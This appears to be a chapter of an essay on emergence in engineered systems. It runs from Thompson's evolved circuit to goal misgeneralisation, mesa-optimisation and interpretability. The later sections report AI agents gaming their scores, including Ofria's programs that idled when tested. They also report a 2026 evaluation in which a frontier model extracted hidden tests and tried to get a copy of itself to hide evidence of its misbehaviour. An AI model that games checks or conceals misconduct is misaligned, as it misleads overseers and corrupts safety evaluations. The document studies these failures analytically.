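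Bedau's definition avoids the difficulty because it doesn't depend on whether anybody is surprised. If a result can be derived only by simulation, even a vastly faster mind would have to simulate. Not everyone accepts that this removes the observer. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Jessica Wilson has objected that the definition still concerns knowledge rather than the system itself, and Joshua Epstein has described it as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the parts and the whole.

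The two definitions are useful for different questions. Bedau's is the one needed to determine whether a system's future can be predicted without simulating each step. But whether builders understand what they have built depends on what those particular people can work out, so a test that refers to an observer is reasonable for that question. The test's weakness is that it counts even a momentary surprise unless the observer also checks whether the surprise lasts.

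In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) therefore emphasised surprise that lasts. They contrasted two imaginary engineering jobs. In one, an engineer lays out tracks for a cart that delivers office mail. If the work is good, the cart does what the plan implies and nobody is surprised. In the other, the engineer uses simulated evolution to produce a robot that collects rubbish. In tests it picks up 72 per cent of the items it finds, and the customer is delighted. But the engineer can give only partial descriptions and educated guesses about how it works, and must evolve it again if the customer wants something different. They called this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expects the robot to work but still cannot explain why it does.

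They reached the same conclusion about neural networks that classify patterns. An observer may know every connection and weight and still be unable to explain fully why the network handles new examples so well. They advised companies to test products of this kind much more strictly than ordinary ones, since no well-understood theory sets limits on what the products might do.

### Thompson's circuit

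The best-known case of a working device that its maker could not explain is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire and set to perform different logical operations. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of these 100 cells did and which neighbours it took signals from.

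The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. A clock or a few external components would have made this trivial, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, so the cells had to measure durations about 100,000 times longer than their own reaction time, which many people thought was impossible.

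He began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was:

(1/10) × |*k*₁ × (sum of the readings for 1 kHz) − *k*₂ × (sum of the readings for 10 kHz)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counted, not which tone produced the high voltage. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It chose parents for the other 49 at random, with better odds for higher-scoring strings. It usually combined two parents, then flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

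The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input. By generation 2,800 the only remaining fault was some flickering on the 10 kHz tone, and by about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

He had still designed a good deal beforehand. Earlier experiments failed because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise it. He also had to adjust the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit that just passed its input to its output would score nothing. Otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits.

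Afterwards, Thompson tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that could carry a signal to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. Then a program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each cell fixed if the circuit still worked. Fixing some cells harmed performance even though they had no connected path to the output. They must have been affecting the circuit in some other way, probably through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. The search had used physical effects in a chip that its manufacturer had designed to work only with zeros and ones.

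The circuit worked over the range of temperatures the chip had experienced during the run, but it malfunctioned when the chip became much hotter or colder. It also performed less well when Thompson loaded the same bits into another area of the chip, until he let it evolve further there. Two areas of silicon made to the same plan differ slightly, and the circuit relied on details of the area where it had first evolved.

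Within a few years, Thompson and a colleague had explained more of how the circuit worked. They found that it was inactive while the input was high, which lasted 500 microseconds per pulse for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. About 200 nanoseconds after the input dropped, the output was correct. So something in the circuit had registered the length of the pulse while the circuit appeared inactive. They checked this in several ways but could not explain how the circuit did it.

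The definitions lead to different conclusions about the circuit. By Chalmers's definition, its ability to tell the tones apart was not emergent, because that was what Thompson wanted, but its use of unconnected cells was. The circuit easily meets the surprise condition of the 1999 test but fits the design condition badly, because Thompson described only the behaviour he wanted and the search found how the parts should interact. Ronald and Sipper noticed the same thing about evolved robots, whose makers usually state the goal in L2, the language of behaviour.

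Whether the chip's behaviour is emergent by Bedau's definition depends on which description of the chip one starts from. A simulation based on the wiring diagram alone would give the wrong result, since the diagram leaves out the physical coupling. Someone who thought the diagram was complete might even conclude that the circuit was strongly emergent. A full physical description would presumably yield the right behaviour, but nobody has shown that simulation is the only way to get it.

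### Creatures that met the wrong goal

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues collected many similar stories from researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on how fast they moved. He hoped for walking or crawling, but some creatures became tall and rigid and moved fast by falling over. He solved the problem by letting them collapse before the measurement began.

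Charles Ofria worked with small programs that copied themselves and mutated. For one experiment, he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose again. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received them. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test. He finally had to track the speed of each line of descent and delete any program that outpaced its ancestors.

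In another case, researchers looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk after being damaged. They asked for gaits that used each foot for different amounts of time, including gaits that used no feet at all, which they expected to be impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

The collection doesn't show how often such things happen, because people remember and submit the striking cases. But the cases show that a score can leave out something its author took for granted, as Wiener had feared with his bottle factory. They also show that people can often find the cause. Sims and Ofria each did, and the explanations are easy to follow.

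### Building without understanding

Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, had already explained in *Vehicles* (1984) why finding the cause of a machine's behaviour can be the hard part. He imagined small carts with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the right speeds up the right wheel, and the cart turns left, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the same lamp speeds up the left wheel, and the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it. An observer might say that the first cart fears the lamp and the second hates it.

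Building one of these carts takes two wires, and the builder understands it completely. Someone who only watches it has to choose among many mechanisms that could produce the same movements, and will tend to imagine one more complicated than the real one. Braitenberg called this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention".

Braitenberg's builder understands the cart because he chose its wiring. Thompson let a search choose his circuit's wiring, so he had to analyse his own invention much as an outsider would. Unlike Braitenberg's observer, though, he could look inside the circuit, hold any cell fixed and measure the effect.

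The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" to mean that a thing can do something well without understanding what it is doing or why. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compared a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church designed by Antoni Gaudí, which looks strikingly similar. Gaudí had plans and reasons, while no termite has either and the colony has no architect. Dennett saw Turing's computer as another example, since it can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

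Dennett's phrase describes what the termite or computer understands, and leaves open what its makers understand. A pocket calculator has competence without comprehension, but its engineers know how it works. Natural selection understands nothing, and no one else was there to understand organisms as they evolved. In Thompson's experiment, neither the search nor the circuit understood anything, but Thompson understood the search thoroughly and the circuit in part.

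### Whether design and emergence exclude each other

Some writers treat design and emergence as opposites. Davidson (2007), a reposted *New Scientist* report, describes another of Thompson's circuits, which distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop". It says that Thompson could not ask the designer how the circuit worked "because there wasn't one". In *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, Channon and Damper look to emergence for behaviour "beyond our manual design capability", and argue that ordinary genetic algorithms, which use artificial selection, are fundamentally inadequate for this. The opposition is fair if "designed" means that somebody specified the mechanism, and in that sense nobody designed the tone circuit. But the circuit would not have existed if Thompson had not chosen the chip, the 100 cells, the tones, the score and the mutation rate.

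Others hold that design and emergence are compatible because they occur at different levels. People design the parts, the rules or the selection process, and the behaviour of the whole, or the mechanism behind it, emerges. *Emergent Morphology*, an account of evolving animated creatures, describes spontaneous emergence as an ideal but says that every experimenter must design a representation at some level. Its author tried many body plans and adjusted the scoring before settling on versions that evolved well. *Explorations in design space* calls the tone circuit's structure foreign to conventional design, yet presents evolution as a way to find better designs. This position fits the evolved machines best, as long as its defenders specify what was designed and what emerged, because without those details it is also true of the car.

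Sceptics argue that "emergence" is only a name for ignorance. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Ronald and colleagues quote, asked whether designers are surprised merely because they have not analysed the parts and their coordination well enough. *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Kim, 2024) objects to the mystery that surrounds the word in discussions of AI. Kim accepts that the predictive ability of neural networks is weakly emergent, but argues that it is "exhaustively determined" by the numbers in the network and the rules for combining them, and can therefore be explained by them. Kim is right that the numbers and rules determine the ability, but it does not follow that they explain it. The tone circuit's behaviour was determined by its physics, yet people who knew the physics still could not explain how it timed a pulse.

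Arkin's suspicion is justified for the flocking birds, the falling creatures and at least part of the tone circuit, where analysis reduced or removed the surprise. It does not fit the R pentomino, because people know the rule and the starting pattern completely but still have to run all 1,103 steps.

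## From 2012: What networks learn besides what they were asked to learn

Thompson's search set 1,800 bits in one corner of a chip. In 2012, gradient descent set the 60 million weights of a network that won the leading image-recognition competition. Within about two years, most researchers in the field had stopped hand-designing the features their programs looked for. Researchers also began to find things in trained networks that nobody had meant to put there. One network contained a neuron that tracked whether a product review was favourable. Other networks competently pursued goals their developers had not intended.

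### Features that nobody wrote

According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), people designed most of the features (measurable properties of an image) that recognition programs used before 2012. A popular method called SIFT finds distinctive points in a picture and divides the area around each into 16 squares. In each square it measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers per point. David Lowe, who invented SIFT in 1999, had reasons for these steps. For instance, he used changes in brightness because they stay much the same when the whole picture gets lighter. Training came only at the end, when a fairly simple classifier learned which numbers went with which objects.

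Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, gave their network the raw pixels instead. The network, later called AlexNet, competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as an error if the right class was not among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. The team got the winning figure by averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network still had an error rate of only 18.2 per cent.

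AlexNet's first layer consists of 96 small filters that slide across the image. A filter multiplies each pixel it covers by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a filter with the weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 gives 80 over four pixels with brightness 10, 10, 50 and 50, but 0 over four equally bright pixels, so it detects an edge between dark and light. A programmer could easily write such a filter, but AlexNet's filters started as random numbers. After training, many of them responded to edges and stripes at particular angles, and others to blobs of colour. Training had partly reproduced the filters people used to design, which is one reason people could recognise them.

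The network did not fit into the memory of one graphics processor, so the team split it across two, which exchanged information only at certain layers. In every run, whatever the random starting weights, the first-layer filters on one processor became largely indifferent to colour, and those on the other became largely specific to it. This division of labour between colour and shape resulted from the designers' choice of wiring, although nobody had specified it.

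No one entered a deep network in the competition in 2010 or 2011, but by 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The change was abrupt because many researchers had seen designing systems by hand as the whole point of their work. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, because it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers were right that a network which recognises cats does not give its makers a theory of how to do so, but wrong to assume that people needed such a theory to build a good system.

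### The designer's job after AlexNet

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, argued in *Software 2.0* (2017) that training neural networks was a new way of programming, in which the programmer chooses the examples and architecture and training sets the weights. He noted that weights are hard to write by hand. If the network fails on some rare case, the programmer adds examples of that case instead of editing the weights.

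He expected that in many applications people would have to choose between a model they understand that is 90 per cent accurate and one they don't understand that is 99 per cent accurate.

Karpathy compared the data and architecture to source code, and training to the compiler that turns that code into a working program. The comparison makes training sound more faithful than it is. A compiler has to preserve what the source code specifies for every possible input, while a dataset gives the right answers only for its own examples. Two networks can produce the same outputs on all of those examples and different outputs on every other input.

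Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, that this helps for a while, and that more general methods then overtake them as computing gets cheaper. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern some 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten systems built on hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. His most recent example was computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods a system needs to make discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

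AlexNet fits this lesson less neatly than Sutton suggests. Its designers wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, so the network needed a good deal of prior knowledge. They slid the same filters across the whole picture, which built in the assumption that a useful pattern is useful wherever it appears. They also enlarged the training set with mirror images, because reflecting a picture of a dog doesn't change what it shows. So they contributed plenty of human knowledge about images, but they put it into the network's design and training data and left the details of recognition to training. Sutton's argument is about performance, but if he is right that systems built from human knowledge keep being outperformed, competition will keep pushing developers towards systems they understand less. This is Karpathy's choice between 90 and 99 per cent, made by a whole industry.

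### A neuron for sentiment

AlexNet's training data was labelled with the objects the network had to recognise. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network at OpenAI without any labels. It read 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte at a time (a byte is usually a single character) and was trained only to predict the next byte. The network had 4,096 units that carried information forward as it read. Training took about a month and updated the weights a million times.

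The researchers then looked for units that helped to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews, and found one that was nearly sufficient on its own. On a standard set of film reviews, they classified 92.30 per cent correctly by checking only whether this unit's value was above or below a threshold, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive value, the network generated reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at a negative value it generated complaints. The negative reviews sometimes contained praise, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

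OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, says the researchers were "very surprised" by this. They had some reason to expect part of it, because they had chosen product reviews to get a good representation of sentiment. Sentiment also helps with prediction, because a reviewer who writes that the zip broke on the first day is more likely to go on to write "waste" than "wonderful". But nothing in the objective required the network to gather this information in a single unit, where people could find and change it. Radford and colleagues called the reason an open question, but suggested that the architecture might encourage this because some of its operations act on each unit separately.

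Chalmers counts a property as emergent if it was not one of the designer's goals. By that definition, the single unit was emergent, but the ability to represent sentiment was not. The unit's usefulness depended heavily on the data. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the network's accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and the researchers thought that product reviews had taught it little about hospitality or atmosphere.

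### Patterns that people overlook

Besides concepts people already have, such as sentiment, networks can learn patterns that people do not notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that a network gets them wrong. The network may label a photograph as a cat when it still looks exactly like a dog. Many researchers took this as a malfunction caused by quirks of the training data or of high-dimensional mathematics.

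Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the altered pixels often contain real information. Suppose a network has to tell dogs from cats, with *y* = 1 for a dog and *y* = −1 for a cat. A feature *f* assigns a number to each image *x*. It is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, meaning that *f* tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst change allowed to every image. For example, a feature with an average of 0.8 is robust if the adversary can lower it only to 0.6. A feature with an average of 0.5 is useful but not robust if the adversary can lower it to −0.4, because it then points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not distinguish robust useful features from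 non-robust ones.

To find out whether such fragile features really carry information, the researchers built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. They took an image, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say cat.
2. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the image as a cat.
3. They labelled the image "cat", although any person would still see a dog.
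4. They did the same for the rest of the training set and trained a new network on the result.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new network classified these photographs with good accuracy. The visible shapes in its training set had almost nothing to do with the labels, so it must have learned faint patterns that the alterations had added and that real photographs of cats also contain. In another version, the researchers relabelled each class as one fixed other class, so that every dog was labelled a cat, for example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks still learned the faint patterns in this version, even though the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

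Ilyas and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse experiment, making a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network that was hard to fool. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that was much harder to fool than usual. So the weakness came partly from the data, and developers could reduce it by changing the data.

The results don't cover every adversarial example. The authors themselves cite a colleague who constructed some that use no informative features. The 2026 paper calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. The patterns are also not wholly alien to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and they did well above chance for most of the images.

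Still, the experiment changes what counts as failure for these networks. The designers wanted a system that recognises dogs by their ears, fur and shape, as people do, but they trained it to get labels right using any patterns in the pixels, and it did. The finding also makes networks harder to explain, because an explanation that mentions only ears and fur may leave out patterns the network relies on.

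### A bad score and a wrong goal

Developers who train an agent to act, rather than to classify, can get an unintended result in two different ways. One is to write down the wrong objective, as Karl Sims did when he scored his simulated creatures on speed and some of them fell over. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described another well-known case. They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are supposed to finish the course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the agent's reward was its score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle for ever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and rammed other boats, but on average the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

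An agent may also learn a different goal even when the objective is right. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route.

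The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which during training was the same as getting the coin. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which did extremely well by the score its makers had written down, the CoinRun agent scored badly because it was no longer pursuing the score.

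How often an agent gets the coin in test levels is a poor measure of whether it is looking for it. In one replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found better evidence by looking at what the agent had learned to value. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and so guides the actor's training. The critic gave much higher values to positions at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right in all 114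 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the end wall instead of the coin, while the actor had learned to move right.

Later work suggests why such an agent may not notice its mistake. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after making a mistake. Its internal state apparently did not represent the coin at all, so the agent could not detect that the coin had moved.

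Langosco and colleagues used "goal" in a modest sense when they credited a game-playing network with one, and they proposed a way to test for it. On a small grid, they compared how probable an agent's path is if the agent is heading for some destination, which could be any square, with how probable it is if the agent just follows a fixed table of moves. One agent kept going to the old position of its target. Its path had a negative log-probability of 14.1 on the first hypothesis and 30 on the second, so the first made the path about *e*^15.9, or eight million, times more probable. Another agent got stuck when its starting point changed. Its negative log-probabilities were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the table of moves. They admit that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, where "goal" remains a summary of behaviour and more than one summary may fit.

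The problem in CoinRun is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent go for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that if the coin was placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it elsewhere too. But both fixes depended on people knowing that they needed to separate "right" from "coin". In a companion experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. People looking at the training data could not have said beforehand whether the agent would follow colour or shape, and both were consistent with the reward it had received.

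### The argument from evolution

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if training produced a search inside a network's weights, rather than a programmer writing the search, as Samuel had for his checkers program. They called the training procedure the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser.

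"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that training on varied tasks may favour networks that contain a search, because a search is a compact way of handling many different situations. A search needs a criterion for comparing options. Training adjusts the network according to its results, so it can leave in place any criterion that gives good results during training. If that criterion differs from the training objective, the network may pursue it skilfully once conditions change, and a more capable search could do more damage. The paper calls the task of preventing this mismatch inner alignment.

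Human evolution is the usual illustration. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who search and plan for food, sex, love and status, which in the past tended to lead to descendants. Now that contraception exists, many people use it to have sex without having children, even though they know how reproduction works. Langosco and colleagues use the same analogy to explain why substitutes for an objective are so common. A hungry animal gets feedback at every meal, but the number of its grandchildren is settled far too late for it to learn from. In another of their experiments, an agent received a reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

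Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people misdescribe training when they treat reward as the thing an agent is trying to get. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update after an action is:

change in weights = step size × reward × slope of log *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the network assigned to the action it took. A reward of zero changes nothing, while a reward of 10 makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward only multiplies the size of the change, and nothing in the formula gives the network a representation of reward or a desire for it. In Turner's view, reward shapes a system much as a chisel shapes a statue, and this doesn't by itself make reward the system's goal.

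CoinRun supports his point, since the agent received reward for coins, but every success strengthened whatever had been moving it to the right. The point also counts against a simple version of the fear about AI, in which any agent trained by reward will naturally try to seize control of the reward. But it also means that developers cannot give a system a goal just by rewarding the right thing. And it does not rule out a system that learns to seek high scores. If attending to the scoring mechanism leads to reward during training, the same formula will strengthen that too.

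Quintin Pope, another researcher, objected in 2023 that evolution is a poor model of how developers train networks. Evolution selects genes, which lay down some of the brain's structure and its built-in rewards, and the brain then learns most of what it knows during a single life. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of the finished network directly. Pope also pointed out that each person's brain learns from the start in the world it lives in, so modern people were not trained in the Stone Age and then released into the modern world. People like ice cream because they have tasted it and found it rewarding, which looks more like successful training than a failure of it.

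These differences make the history of contraception weak evidence about how often trained networks will end up with the wrong goals. Unlike evolution, developers can also anticipate a likely confusion and add levels with the coin in the middle. But the evidence for goal misgeneralisation does not depend on the analogy. In CoinRun, gradient descent acted directly on the network's weights, the reward was correct, and the agent still learned to head to the right. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation, or mesa-optimisation, since a network can pursue the wrong goal without containing any search. Evolution is an example of one optimiser producing another with different aims, but researchers have to examine networks to find out whether gradient descent does the same.

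### Cheating in tests of frontier models

By 2026, developers were dealing with the same gap in systems that could work on a software task for hours. A system that gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task is said to be reward hacking. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, found so much reward hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not say how capable the model was. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

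METR normally reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
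| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. They differ so much because success can mean passing the check or doing the task as intended, and the model often passed the check without doing the task as intended. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating in its own documentation, so the finding is unlikely to be an artefact of one evaluator's methods. But METR also says that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test.

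METR tested the finished model and did not study its training, so its results don't show which kind of failure this was. If exploits had earned reward during training, the developers' objective was at fault, as in CoastRunners. If training had rewarded only honest solutions, the model may have learned to satisfy whatever checks its work, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues could tell the two apart because they knew the reward exactly and could move the coin. The attack on Hugging Face is a similar case, since METR concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had acted mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent trained on many scored tasks might well learn to treat the scorer as part of the problem, but that explanation is a guess.

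Turner's argument doesn't settle the matter either. His formula explains how reward could strengthen a habit of exploiting tests without giving the model any desire for reward. The distinction matters very little to an outside company whose systems are attacked, but it matters more to developers who want to prevent a repetition. Better training examples might correct a collection of habits, while a general aim of scoring well might carry over to the next scorer. Tuning can also have effects well beyond its target, including broad misbehaviour after training on one narrow task, so developers cannot assume that removing one exploit leaves everything else unchanged.

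METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents. It credited OpenAI's monitoring and its policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. But in some incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore said that it might worry more if future models appeared to cheat much less, because the usual tests before release could not show whether they had learned to do the tasks honestly or to avoid detection.

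## 2013 to 2023: First attempts to read trained networks

METR could not tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour whether the model had learned a collection of tricks or a general aim of scoring well. In principle, someone could find out by looking inside the network, where every weight is visible but unlabelled. Samuel could read his checkers formula because he had defined its terms himself. Anyone reading a trained network has to work out what the activity of its parts stands for and how the weights turn one pattern of activity into the next.

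Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University made an early attempt to read a trained network in 2013. They traced the activity of units in a network like AlexNet back to the pixels that caused it. Their pictures showed that the first layer responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to few in between. They made that layer's filters smaller, moved them across the image in shorter steps, and got a more accurate network. The pictures showed what the units responded to but revealed little about how the weights produced those responses.

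### A short recipe and a long result

Some researchers doubted that anyone could get much further. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how it told a cat from a dog.

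Lillicrap and Kording thought that people can understand only what they can describe compactly. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. In Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position, and any short list of rules leaves out many others that matter. They expected object recognition to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No principle generates this list, so a network that uses these facts has to store them. Engineers had shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, but could not easily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand the smaller versions either.

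Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording questioned whether brains have a similarly useful intermediate level of description, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime's experience. They advised neuroscientists to study how brains learn instead of how the finished brain works. They allowed that someone might yet find an intermediate language in which people could write a good vision network directly, without training it, and they did not claim to have proved that trained networks are incomprehensible.

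The recipe looks less compact once it includes the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether scientists must include all of ImageNet in their description of vision. Lillicrap and Kording accept that the data cannot be compressed, so they can state only the training procedure briefly.

Others expect the trained network to be partly compressible as well. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network can handle new inputs only to the extent that it has picked up regularities in its data, and that these regularities make a compact description possible. Both sides may be right, since a network may contain many facts that nobody can shorten by much, like the entries in a telephone directory, as well as some methods that people can describe briefly, like how to look up a number. The researchers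 who set out to read networks were mostly looking for the methods.

### Curves, dogs and cars

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, drew on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mainly in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet. They made three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer, and often to a single neuron.
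2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

The team called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

Their clearest example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and the family covers all orientations. The team tested this in seven ways. They generated images that excited a neuron as strongly as possible, and these images showed curves. They checked which photographs excited it, and drew artificial curves, lines and corners to see whether it responded only to the curves. When they rotated a picture, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the next in the family started. They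 examined the weights leading into the neurons, and checked that later neurons used the output to detect curved shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights of some curve detectors by hand, and these behaved much like the originals.

The weights make sense to a person who knows what they connect. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, each connected to it by a 5 by 5 grid of weights. If the simpler detector has the same orientation, the grid contains an arc of positive weights surrounded by zeros and small negative numbers, so the neuron responds more strongly when short pieces of curve lie along the arc. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc and weaken the response. The hand-set version does on a small scale what Lillicrap and Kording thought would require a new language,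 though it covers only a few neurons of a much larger vision network. Even in these neurons, the team did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

Training had also produced structures the researchers did not expect. Some neurons respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Another circuit detects dogs' heads using separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, although the network could have simply responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later layer combines them. The researchers were somewhat surprised that gradient descent could learn this.

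For their third claim, Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in several other networks, including AlexNet, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

The main obstacle to reading circuits was the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The team checked that it was not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can interpret one at a time. Elsewhere in the network, a neuron detected only cars, by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spread this information over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The team called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same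 place, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

### A network that adds on a circle

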